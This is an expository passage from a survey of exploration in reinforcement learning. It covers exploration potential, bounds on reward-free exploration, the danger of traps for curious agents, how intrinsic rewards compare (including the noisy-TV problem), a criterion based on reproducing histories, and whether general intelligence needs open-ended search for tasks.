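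In the switch example, pulling the switch is optimal in the good environment. It is worth 1 there, but the agent estimates its value at 0.4, so the error is 0.6. The safe action is optimal in the bad environment, and the agent knows its value exactly. The exploration potential is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.24, and it stays at 0.24 as long as the agent does not pull the switch. The agent can calculate this number because the formula does not refer to the true environment.

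Leike proves that the greedy policy, which always does what currently looks best, falls short of the optimum by at most

(error in the agent's estimate for the greedy policy) + EP / w(μ)

where μ is the true environment. In the switch example, if the environment is good, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6, which correctly bounds the actual shortfall of 0.5. If the agent follows the greedy policy, the first term goes to 0, since agents learn the value of what they do. If EP also goes to 0, so does the shortfall, because the probability of the true environment stays above zero.

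If exploration potential falls to zero, the greedy policy therefore becomes optimal, but the agent that did the exploring may not. An agent that rotates through a set of slot machines forever will learn all their payout rates, and its exploration potential will go to zero, but it will never earn more than the average machine pays. Leike acknowledges that an agent must gradually replace exploration with the greedy policy, so his description of the criterion as "necessary and sufficient" for asymptotic optimality assumes that the agent does this.

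An asymptotically optimal agent's EP must fall to zero if every environment in the class has a strongly unique optimal policy, meaning that any policy whose value approaches the optimum must also come to behave like the optimal one. The agent then ends up following the optimal policy, and so learns its value. EP need not fall to zero when there are ties. Suppose one button always pays 0.5, and another either always pays 0.5 or always pays 0, with equal probability. An agent that always presses the first button is optimal in both cases. But if the formula breaks the tie in favour of the second button, EP stays at 0.125 forever, because the agent never learns what that button pays.

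Leike compares his measure, exploration potential, with information gain using three slot machines whose rewards vary around averages of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. Each pull gives the same amount of information about the machine pulled, so an agent that maximises information gain keeps pulling the third machine a constant share of the time, although it is obviously the worst. If the agent pulls each machine equally often, its average reward is about 0.03 per pull. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two machines. If each machine's rewards have a variance of 1, a standard estimate is that in 10,000 pulls an efficient agent needs about 7 of the third machine but around 1,800 of the second, because 0.5 is much harder to tell apart from 0.6 than −1 is.

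Leike's experiment used four slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. His algorithm, MinEP, always chooses the action expected to reduce exploration potential the most. After 10,000 steps it had lost less reward on average than UCB1, a standard method that favours machines it has tried less often. But it did worse than Thompson sampling and than OCUCB, which is given the number of steps in advance and stopped exploring at around step 700. Always playing the best machine loses no reward, but exploration potential hardly fell under that strategy because it gathers no information about the other machines. MinEP's respectable result probably depends on the simplicity of slot machines, where looking for the best option and using it are nearly the same activity. Leike warns that MinEP is generally a poor way to earn reward in environments with several states.

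### Exploring once for every possible reward

Exploration potential doesn't count knowledge that could not affect the agent's current task, but an agent that will be given other tasks may need that knowledge. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies the extreme case, in which the agent first explores an environment for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one chosen by an adversary, and has to find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has collected.

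The environment has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent's policy may fall short of the best possible total by at most ε. Jin and colleagues' method has four stages:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, set a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and use an existing algorithm to find policies that get there.
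2. Follow a random mixture of these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each next state is after each action.
4. When the real reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

In the corridor, the temporary reward for cell 2 would teach the agent to press R, although no task yet requires it.

The method ignores any state that even the policy most likely to reach it would reach with a probability below ε/(2SH²). With 100 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, that is about one in 800,000. Ignoring these states reduces the total reward by at most ε/2, because there are at most S of them at each of the H steps and reaching one affects at most H rewards. Every other combination of state, step and action appears in the records at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as under the policy that visits it most.

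Jin and colleagues' method needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes when ε is small, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also proved that any method needs at least S²AH²/ε², whereas SAH²/ε² are enough for a single known reward. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a higher lower bound of S²AH³/ε² for environments whose probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next, which matches the number of episodes the best known methods need. The table gives the current bounds for such environments, with an example for S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 0.1.

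| Rewards to prepare for | Episodes that suffice | Episodes that any method needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² | SAH³/ε² | 320 million |
| M, known in advance | SAH³ log M/ε² | SAH³ min(log M, S)/ε² | 2.2 billion for M = 1,000 |
| Any, named afterwards | S²AH³/ε² | S²AH³/ε² | 32 billion |

The example is useful only for comparing the rows, since the constants and remaining logarithms could change the totals considerably.

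Preparing for every possible reward takes S times as much exploration as preparing for one, where S is the number of states. With a single reward, the agent only has to estimate the average value of the next state for each action. To prepare for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of each of the S possible next states, because some reward could depend on each of them.

The middle row comes from *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The paper's algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate of its performance for each reward, and trains more on the rewards where these estimates differ most. It uses all its data for every reward, which works because the rewards do not affect how the environment behaves. Doubling the number of rewards therefore adds only a small fixed amount to the exploration required.

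An agent that learned each task separately would do much worse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that reward-free exploration needs fewer samples than separate learning once the number of tasks M exceeds the number of states S, at about 100 tasks in the example. If the agent knows the tasks in advance and learns them together, reward-free exploration needs fewer samples only when log M exceeds S, at around 10⁴³ tasks.

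Having to prepare for every possible reward increases the exploration an agent needs more than not knowing the reward while exploring does. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) considers a fixed list of rewards that the agent sees only after exploring. If the length of the list grows no faster than a power of S, A and H, the leading term is still SAH³/ε², as for one known reward. However, the bound contains an extra term that dominates unless ε is extremely small. By Ridel and Cohen's figures, ε would have to be below about one eight-millionth in an environment as small as the corridor with 20 steps. With their own method, ε only has to be below about 0.01. Chen and Zhang's bound has no such term, but their agent sees the rewards from the start.

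These bounds are the most direct formal link between exploration and generality over goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is competent at enough goals must have an accurate model of its environment, and the bounds on reward-free exploration give an amount of experience that is enough to learn a model that serves every reward. But the two results measure competence differently. If the best policy would reach a goal state with probability one in a million, an agent that never reaches it loses almost no expected reward, so it can still satisfy Jin and colleagues' guarantee, even though its failure rate on that goal is 1 by Richens and colleagues' standard.

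The bounds also assume that the agent can list every state, which is impossible when the states are camera images or conversations. Agents in such environments have to generalise from features that different states share. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives a method that needs about H⁵d²/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of d known models. It also cites a proof that the number of episodes grows exponentially with H when only the values of the best actions have a simple linear form. An agent can therefore explore a very large environment efficiently for all rewards only if the environment's transitions have some simple structure.

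### Curiosity and traps

In all these results, the agent restarts after each episode, so getting stuck in a bad state wastes at most H steps. Without restarts, the agent can stay stuck for all its remaining steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat*, by the three researchers who devised Inq, proves that agents like Inq cannot avoid this danger. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or permanently lose the ability to cause it. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

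The main step of the proof shows that such an agent must try everything over and over. Suppose an agent keeps returning to the edge of a pit and has stepped forward 50 times, surviving each time. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st step forward. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't refuse the 51st step forever, and the same argument applies to the 52nd. If each step has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

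The proof assumes that the true environment never offers nearly maximal rewards indefinitely. An agent that already had such rewards could stop exploring, because nothing could be much better. The existing asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even then.

The word "incapacitated" in the title is less well supported than "killed", because the theorem would also hold for an agent that permanently filled in the pit and carried on with its work. The researchers acknowledge that a chess program is not incapacitated by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could become unable to do so only by losing most of its other abilities. This is plausible for an agent with a body, tools and many ways to come to harm, but the argument is informal and the theorem does not depend on it.

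Asymptotic optimality does not penalize an agent for any of this. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper about a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, points out that every policy is asymptotically optimal once it is in a trap, and recommends taking the property "with a grain of salt". Regret is a stricter standard, which compares an agent's total reward with what it could have earned from the start. But no agent can have low regret in every environment. For example, an agent may have to press one of two buttons without any evidence about which leads to a reward of 1 forever and which leads to 0. Whatever it does, it loses at least half of the possible reward on average in at least one arrangement of the buttons.

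### Ways to avoid ruin

One reply is to leave exploration to a mentor who already knows the dangers. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proposes an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it decides to explore, and explores more often when it expects to learn more. The mentor can be a human or an existing program, and doesn't have to be an expert. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of handing over control goes to 0. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

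This replaces optimality with a more modest goal, since Mentee may never discover anything that its mentor would not have tried. Mentee can also still be dangerous, because when it isn't exploring, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs. If it gave the good environment in the switch example a probability of 0.6, it would pull the switch, even if its mentor never did.

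*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* reports that Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions: the agent can see the current state, there are finitely many states, and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Her agent takes an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor do so. Its total regret is then finite, so it learns to act well and avoids permanent losses. In a corridor with a pit beyond cell 2, it would never press R in cell 2 unless the mentor had done so first. The method depends on recurring states, so it could not help a program that holds conversations, which never returns to exactly the same situation.

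Another option is to restrict the class of environments. If an agent can always get from any state to any other, as in the original corridor, no mistake is permanent and fairly simple exploration is enough. Much of reinforcement learning makes this assumption. But if the assumption is false, the agent can get permanently stuck, because an algorithm designed for environments without traps isn't built to avoid them.

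A weaker assumption allows traps but requires that the agent can learn about each one before reaching it. An agent that could throw a stone into the pit would not have to jump in to find out how deep it is. People rely on this when they use what they know about small explosions to avoid large ones. The assumption is hard to turn into a precise condition. Requiring that some cautious policy avoids the traps rules out very little, since any algorithm that learns safely in a class of environments would count as such a policy. The condition also has to limit how much the cautious policy may know or compute at the start. Even then, the assumption cannot cover the two buttons, which give no warning.

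Designers can also limit exploration directly, for example by allowing only actions that the agent can probably reverse. This would keep the agent out of the pit if its model of the pit's edge were good enough, but it would also keep the agent from ever pulling the switch, even if the agent were 99% sure that the environment was good.

Finally, a designer can give up asymptotic optimality and let the agent stop exploring when it expects more reward from not exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* calls it reasonable for AIXI to do this, given what happens to agents that never stop. In the switch example, refusing to pull at a probability of 0.4 gives the higher expected reward. But the agent's safety and breadth then both depend on its prior. An agent with a dogmatic prior also refuses to explore because it expects ruin, so it never gets the evidence that would show it is wrong.

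## Which exploration rewards lead to useful knowledge

An agent that maximises the reward for its task stops exploring once it expects further exploration to reduce its total reward. Designers can keep it exploring by adding an intrinsic reward, such as one for surprise or novelty, which the agent computes from its own experience rather than from the task. However, some experiences can earn a lot of intrinsic reward without teaching the agent anything.

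### Four common rewards

**Visit counts.** The agent earns more for observations it has seldom had:

r = 1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of times it has had the same observation before. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so designers estimate N from how much a predictor's probability for an image rises after seeing it once more. They call this estimate a pseudo-count.

**Prediction error.** The agent earns more for observations it did not expect:

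r = −log₂ q(o)

where q(o) is the probability that its model gave to the observation o. This is log loss, used as a reward instead of a penalty. Other versions use the distance between the predicted and the actual observation.

**Information gain.** The agent earns more when an observation changes its beliefs:

r = Σ p(ν) · log₂(p(ν)/q(ν))

where the sum runs over the possible environments ν, and q(ν) and p(ν) are the agent's probabilities for ν before and after the observation.

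**Empowerment.** The agent earns more in situations where it has more influence over what it will observe:

r = max I(A; O)

where A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation at the end of it, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions.

Three devices show how much these rewards differ. A screen shows heads or tails at random, and the agent knows that it is random. A sealed note contains a fixed answer, and the agent at first considers yes and no equally likely. A lamp has a switch that the agent already understands. The table gives the reward for the first and the hundredth use of each device, if the agent counts each device's uses separately.

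| Reward | Random screen | Note | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.1 |
| Prediction error | 1 bit, then 1 bit | 1 bit, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Information gain | 0, then 0 | 1 bit, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Empowerment | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1 bit, then 1 bit |

The note is the only thing the agent can learn from, and information gain is the only reward that singles it out. But information gain rewards useless facts as well as useful ones, the fault that exploration potential was meant to correct.

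### The noisy screen

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a screen showing random noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that designers who reward prediction error assume that the error will fall as the agent learns, but in front of a noisy screen it stays high forever.

The five-cell corridor has a milder version of the trap. An agent with a perfect model of the corridor still gets an average surprise of 0.47 bits from pressing L, which works 90% of the time, and 0.97 bits from pressing R, which works 60% of the time. If surprise is its only reward, it will press R forever, although it has nothing left to learn about either action.

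*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the reward for prediction error and its problem with noise to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. His first remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Noise then earns no reward in the long run, because the error it causes does not fall.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tried another remedy, predicting only changes that the agent might have caused or that might affect it. An agent with curiosity as its only reward crossed a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, then trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 standard environments, including many Atari games. The agents did surprisingly well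 by the games' own scores. A player who makes progress in such games usually reaches scenes it has not yet learned to predict, so progress tends to increase the curiosity reward.

But the method failed when Burda and colleagues gave an agent a "remote control" for a noisy TV, so that its own actions changed the picture. Ignoring whatever the agent cannot affect does not filter out this noise, because the agent does affect it.

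A later method, random network distillation (RND), rewards the agent for seeing images on which a trained network cannot yet match the output of a fixed, randomly generated network. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the reward from a screen that flips between a few pictures soon fades. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that a screen with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep the agent watching forever.

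*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured how noise affects learning in a grid of 30 by 30 cells, half of which displayed new random pixels at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the average prediction error on the 450 learnable cells was 2.22 when RND received the agent's row and column, and 6.84 when it received the pixels and computed the reward by the same rule. The error was roughly three times as high with pixels because random pixels register as novel.

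Information gain avoids the trap because an image that the agent knows to be random does not change its beliefs about the environment. If the agent has to learn that the screen is random, it gets some reward at first, then less and less. This depends on the agent's prior, though. Suppose the agent considers only deterministic environments, in which a fixed, unknown sequence of heads and tails determines what the screen shows. Every flip then rules out half of the remaining sequences and gives the agent a full bit of reward, so it stays trapped. The agent can avoid this only if its prior includes environments in which the screen is random.

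### Comparing explorers by the histories they can reproduce

Judging whether a reward leads to good exploration requires a standard that does not come from the reward. In their October 2026 preprint *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett propose a standard based on what an agent could have learned by acting differently. AI systems helped with much of the work and wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Such a check confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the paper's formula for a reward matches the one other researchers published.

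A "world" in their paper is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Suppose one policy has produced a history. A converter is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns this history into an imitation of the history another policy would have produced from the start. The converter knows both policies but not the world. Its error in a given world is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the real thing give to any event. The reproduction error is then

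δ = min over converters of (max over worlds of the converter's error)

One policy explores at least as well as another if, for histories of any length from the other policy, it can bring δ as close to zero as desired by collecting enough data. It explores strictly better if the reverse is not also true.

For example, an agent that has read the note can imitate one that watched the random screen by tossing a coin. The reverse is impossible, because watching the screen gives an agent no information about the answer in the note.

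This standard measures a kind of usefulness that does not depend on the task. If the reproduction error is 0.05, then for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, someone who decides using the imitation has an expected payoff at most 0.05 lower than someone who has the real history. The standard also counts opportunities the agent has permanently lost, which a test of what the agent can still predict from its present position would miss.

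### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues then build an environment in which several well-known rewards lead to the worse choice. It contains an alarm that will ring once or never. The agent has an "inspect" button and two "play" buttons, and its first press sets the mode permanently.

- If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off.
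- If it plays, it does not learn this, but the display stays active. From then on, the display shows a digit that depends on the agent's latest press, in a random colour.

In both modes, readings of the display alternate with readings of the alarm. The agent knows all of this except whether and when the alarm will ring. Its prior assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first alarm reading, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on.

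Inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected can perfectly imitate one that played by copying its own alarm readings and generating the display's digits and colours from the known rules. An agent that played cannot imitate one that inspected, because silence up to any given moment is compatible with both a later ring and no ring.

Suppose an agent inspects with probability s. Compare the world in which the alarm never rings with a world in which it rings only after the agent has stopped collecting data. If the agent inspected, its history contains the right answer. If it played, its history looks the same in both worlds, so a converter can do no better than toss a coin for the answer, and is wrong half the time. The reproduction error is therefore

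δ = (1 − s)/2

or 0 for an agent that always inspects, 0.2 for one that inspects 60% of the time, and 0.5 for one that never does. Collecting more data does not reduce it.

The next table gives the total reward for each choice, calculated from the paper's definitions. The count bonus is the expected undiscounted sum over 100 steps for an agent that keeps pressing the second play button after choosing to play. The other totals use a discount factor of 0.9, and the empowerment total leaves out the first step, which is the same for both choices.

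| Reward | Inspect | Play | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | about 20 | about 30 | Playing |
| Prediction error | 2.7 bits | 8.0 bits | Playing |
| Empowerment | 0 | 4.7 bits | Playing |
| Information gain | 1.7 bits | 1.3 bits | Inspecting |

The count bonus favours playing because an active display keeps producing several different observations, while an agent that has inspected sees almost nothing but zeros. Prediction error favours playing because each random colour gives one bit of surprise, even when the agent knows that the colours are random. Empowerment favours playing because the agent can choose the digit. In the long run, an agent that inspects with probability s has an average empowerment of (1 − s)/2 bits per step. Its reproduction error happens to have the same formula, so maximising empowerment in this environment also maximises the error.

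These preferences don't depend on the particular figures in the table. Viteri and colleagues prove that playing is optimal for prediction error and empowerment at every discount factor below 1, and for the count bonus over any run of 64 steps or more. They don't study whether a learning algorithm would find the optimal policies.

An error of one half arguably exaggerates what the playing agent lacks. After ten silent alarm readings, the chance of a later ring under the agent's own prior is only about 0.1%. The error stays at one half because the standard is based on the worst possible world, and there is always a world in which the alarm rings just after the agent stops listening. For an agent that trusts its prior, the main benefit of inspecting is getting the answer sooner.

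But the rewards would favour playing even without this technicality. If the alarm were disconnected, the first press would be the only chance to learn the answer, and an agent that plays would remain completely uncertain forever. Visit counts, prediction error and empowerment would still reward playing more, for the same reasons.

Three other rewards fail in small examples with only two possible worlds, where one action reveals an unknown bit. The objection does not apply to these examples either.

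- The maximum occupancy principle rewards randomness in both actions and their results. In the example, reading the bit has one possible result and a noisy alternative has two. The reward is highest when all three are equally likely, so the best policy reads the bit only a third of the time, and its reproduction error is 1/3.
- State-visitation entropy rewards an agent for spreading its time evenly over states. The best policy never reads the bit, because moving to a random state spreads its time more evenly. The error is 1/2.
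- "Diversity Is All You Need" rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they lead to. Two skills can be perfectly distinguishable even if neither reads the bit. The best sets of skills read it at most half the time, with errors between 1/4 and 1/2.

### Paying for the path of learning

A reward based on the agent's beliefs does not guarantee good exploration. Another of the preprint's examples has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four bits. The agent can choose FULL, which reveals all four bits at once, or PARTIAL, which reveals three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. FULL is strictly better exploration. An agent that chose PARTIAL has to guess the fourth bit, so its reproduction error is 1/2.

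The table compares four rewards for a change in beliefs from q to p, without discounting.

| Reward | Formula | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Σ p · log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | Σ \|p − q\| | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The absolute reward shows the problem most clearly. Each bit that PARTIAL reveals rules out half of the remaining worlds. The eliminated worlds lose a total probability of one half and the others gain one half, so each bit earns 1, and three bits earn 3. FULL raises the true world's probability from 1/16 to 1, a gain of 15/16, and the other fifteen worlds lose the same amount in total. That earns 1.88, and no single change of belief can earn more than 2. PARTIAL earns more because the reward adds up the size of each change in belief, and its three smaller changes total more than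 FULL's one larger change.

The information and Brier rewards avoid this because, on average, their totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. An agent that learns four bits earns four bits of information gain, whether it learns them one at a time or all at once.

The Hellinger and absolute rewards sometimes favour the right choice, as in the alarm environment, where both favour inspecting. Heavy discounting can also correct them by accident. At a discount factor of 0.5, the absolute reward for PARTIAL falls to 1.75, slightly less than for FULL, because two of the three bits arrive late.

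### When a cumulative reward selects the better explorer

Viteri and colleagues prove that the total information gain, and likewise the total Brier reward, is always higher for a policy that explores strictly better, provided that three conditions hold:

1. There are finitely many possible worlds.
2. The agent's prior gives each of them a positive probability.
3. The total is undiscounted and has no time limit.

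If some available policy explores at least as well as every other, then the policies with the highest total are exactly those that explore this well. The theorem holds even if no policy can identify the true world with certainty.

The first two conditions connect the average case with the worst case. If the least likely world has probability a, a converter whose average error is ε can have an error of at most ε/a in any one world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 anywhere. The alarm environment has infinitely many worlds with ever smaller probabilities, so there is no smallest a, and the guarantee fails. Every policy there, whether it inspects or plays, eventually earns the same two bits of information gain. (The preprint extends the result to some infinite sets of worlds, under a technical condition that the alarm environment does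 not meet.)

Discounting removes the tie in the alarm environment, but in other environments it can make an agent choose the worse exploratory action. Suppose an agent can take only one of two actions. The first reveals two bits immediately, and the second reveals the same two bits plus two more, all after ten steps. The second action is strictly better exploration, but at a discount factor of 0.9 its four bits are worth only about 1.4, so an agent that maximises discounted information gain takes the first.

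Even with a perfect reward, some exploration strategies cannot be ranked. Suppose an agent can read only one of two unknown bits and reads the first with probability s. Its reproduction error is (1 − s)/2 for another agent that reads the first bit and s/2 for one that reads the second. Lowering one error raises the other, so no choice of s explores strictly better than any other.

The preprint also constructs a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, whatever the set of worlds:

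J = 1 − Σ wⱼ · ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the smallest error with which the agent can eventually reproduce the jth history on an infinite list, and the weights wⱼ are positive and sum to 1. The weights are a free choice, as they were for universal intelligence, but this is less of a problem here because they can change the order of two policies only when each reproduces something that the other cannot.

However, no general method can compute J. One could write a policy that reveals a hidden bit only if some other program eventually stops. Its score would depend on whether that program stops, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. J is therefore more useful for checking other rewards in small examples than for training agents.

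### A planning study with 22 sets of worlds

To compare the rewards over short runs, the researchers computed policies for 22 sets of four or eight worlds. They designed seven sets by hand, using noisy sensors, delayed readings and irreversible choices, and generated the other fifteen at random. They gave the planner a model of how each world responds but did not specify which world it was in, so the study involved no learning from samples.

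Besides information gain, the Brier reward and a count bonus, they tried two objectives based on their own criterion. One minimises the average error in reproducing the histories of all 128 possible three-step plans, and the other minimises the largest of these errors. For each set of worlds, they fixed six three-step policies as references, one from each of these five methods and one from random action. For each method, they then counted the sets in which its history could reproduce all six references with an error of at most 0.02.

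| Method | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 1 of 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Visit count | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Smallest average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Smallest maximum error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

With five steps, the count bonus did little better than random action, while the information and Brier rewards succeeded at least twice as often as random action. The two new objectives did best, but only at five steps; at four, the Brier reward did better than both.

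In a harder test, the planners took three steps and had to reproduce all 32,768 possible four-step plans. Judged by its worst failure, the policy with the smallest average error beat the Brier policy in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. It won in only six sets and lost in 15 against a policy that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward. So even among methods that aim directly at reproduction error, how the errors are combined matters a great deal.

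This is weak evidence for the new objectives. Both tests favour them by measuring nearly the same thing that they optimise, and Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark, they fixed the criteria in advance and compared a related objective with the Brier reward at guessing facts about the world. Across ten sets of worlds, the related objective tied five times and lost five times. Viteri and colleagues do not claim that their objectives are better in general.

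### Predicted information gain

Information gain as defined above is known only after the observation, while an agent that wants to explore has to choose its action beforehand. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, derived an estimate that the agent can compute in advance, which they call predicted information gain (PIG):

PIG(a, s) = Σ p̂(s*) · D(p̂ after seeing s* ‖ p̂)

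Here p̂ is the agent's current estimate of what action a does in state s, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The agent calculates how each possible result s* would change its estimate, then averages these changes, weighting each by the result's estimated probability. Little and Sommer proved that if the agent's prior is correct, PIG equals the expected fall in missing information, which measures a model's total error.

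PIG shrinks as the agent learns. If the prior treats all success rates as equally likely, PIG is 0.08 bits for an untried action with two possible results, and about 0.00007 bits after 100 tries of which half succeeded. An agent that follows PIG would therefore soon lose interest in a random screen.

They tested PIG in the same three kinds of simulated world as random action. The first agent used PIG in the simplest way, taking whichever action had the highest PIG at each step. A second agent used PIG to plan about ten steps ahead. The table compares both agents with random action, and also compares the first agent with an imaginary learner that can jump to any state before it acts. The averages cover 200 worlds of each kind.

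| World | Extra missing information over time, next-step PIG against the jumping learner | Next-step PIG against random action | Effect of planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 states, every transition possible | 2% | No improvement | Little room for any |
| Maze with 36 rooms | 259% | No improvement | Largest gain |
| 10 states, actions with one, two or three possible results | 127% | Faster learning | Moderate gain |

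Directed exploration built a better model than random action in two of the three kinds of world. In mazes, one of the two, it did so only when the agent planned ahead, because an agent may have to cross several familiar rooms, where PIG for the next step is low, to reach an unfamiliar one. In the first kind, random action was already close to the limit.

Count-based exploration did much worse than planned PIG. An agent that always took the action it had tried least often in its current state learned no faster than a random agent in any of the worlds. An agent that headed for the least-visited states learned faster than a random agent in mazes, but by a much smaller margin than planned PIG, and it learned more slowly than a random agent in the other two worlds. Visiting every state equally often is inefficient when some actions take many more trials to learn than others.

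How the agent pursues a reward can matter as much as which reward it pursues. One of the older methods rewarded the most recent change in the agent's model and used Q-learning, which learns the value of actions from experience without planning. It generally did worse than random action. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, an earlier version of the same work, tests the reward separately from the way the agent pursues it. PIG did about as badly as the older reward when the agent used Q-learning, and the older reward matched PIG in mazes once the agent planned ahead with it. PIG kept its advantage only in the worlds where actions have one, two or three results.

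PIG estimates the fall in missing information, so it should do well when missing information is the score. Little and Sommer therefore also interrupted the agents' exploration and had them use their models to plan routes to given states and to collect as much reward as possible in 100 steps. Planned PIG was the only strategy in the top group for both tasks in every kind of world. It also did better than BOSS, an established reinforcement learning algorithm that had explored by navigating to targets it chose at random. So the knowledge that PIG gathered was useful for tasks the agents had not known about while exploring.

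These worlds were tiny, and the agents began with the correct prior. A wrong prior could make PIG fail the way AIXI does, because an agent calculates PIG from its own beliefs. Suppose an agent starts with the beliefs it would have after seeing an action succeed in 500 of 1,000 tries. It expects to gain less than a millionth of a bit of information from trying the action once, so it will prefer almost any other action, even if this one works every time.

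## Exploration across tasks and general intelligence

The exploration rewards described so far send an agent to unfamiliar parts of an environment chosen for it. Exploring the whole corridor would teach an agent nothing about chess. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* concludes that a system can keep becoming more general only if the system itself, or the people and programs that train it, also search for new environments and tasks.

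### From finite data to endless search

The argument starts from the premise that every dataset and simulator is finite. A dataset leaves out most facts and stays the same while the world changes. The paper's running example is a virtual assistant that talks to people and runs errands for them on the web. If it learns from a fixed collection of conversations and web pages, it soon falls behind new products, events and website designs. A simulator with adjustable settings has the same limit, because it can vary only what its designers allowed for. Exploring more inside the simulator doesn't help, because that changes only how often the agent meets situations the simulator could already produce.

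The second premise is that general competence has no fixed list of tasks, so the paper compares systems instead of scoring them. System A is more general than system B on a set of tasks if A reaches a threshold on more of the tasks than B, and does at least as well as B on every task where B reaches the threshold. An "increasingly general intelligence" is a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense.

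The third premise is that a system learns most at the edge of its ability. It gains nothing from tasks it has mastered and very little from tasks that are far too hard. The search must therefore keep finding tasks that the system cannot yet do but could learn efficiently, and whose solutions do not conflict with what it learns from other tasks.

The paper reports no experiments, and its comparison between systems is too strict to support one of its claims. It predicts that an increasingly general system will eventually overtake every system that is not increasingly general. But a program that masters a new kind of maze every day improves forever without becoming more general than a chess program, because it never matches that program at chess. The paper also uses endless mazes to show that novelty is different from capability, and adds that an agent that can do everything in Minecraft should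 not be trusted to drive a car. The prediction holds only if the system's search eventually reaches the tasks that other systems can do.

### Whether broad data could be enough

A finite dataset can still be enough to learn a general skill. For example, a learner can learn from a few thousand worked sums how to add numbers that appear in none of them. The first premise shows that data leave things out, but not that a system trained on the data will fail at whatever is missing.

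Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a more careful claim in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They accept that a sufficient dataset is possible, since any superhuman AI will have consumed a finite amount of data by the time it exists, but they doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. People seldom record how ideas and inventions developed, and which data are worth collecting next depends on what the learner already knows. The objection about broad data then depends on how efficiently the data can be collected.

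Recent results do not settle that question. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, which is consistent with the criticism that such systems stop learning when their training data end. But ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026, which makes it hard to maintain that models built on huge datasets cannot cope with new rules. This rise does not show that broad data were enough, because the developers may also have trained their models on similar games.

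The conclusion is also difficult to test because the paper counts so much as exploration. If engineers notice that their assistant can produce few song lyrics and use a program to collect more, the paper counts that as exploration. A company that improves its model through targeted data collection therefore confirms the argument, even if the model itself never explores.

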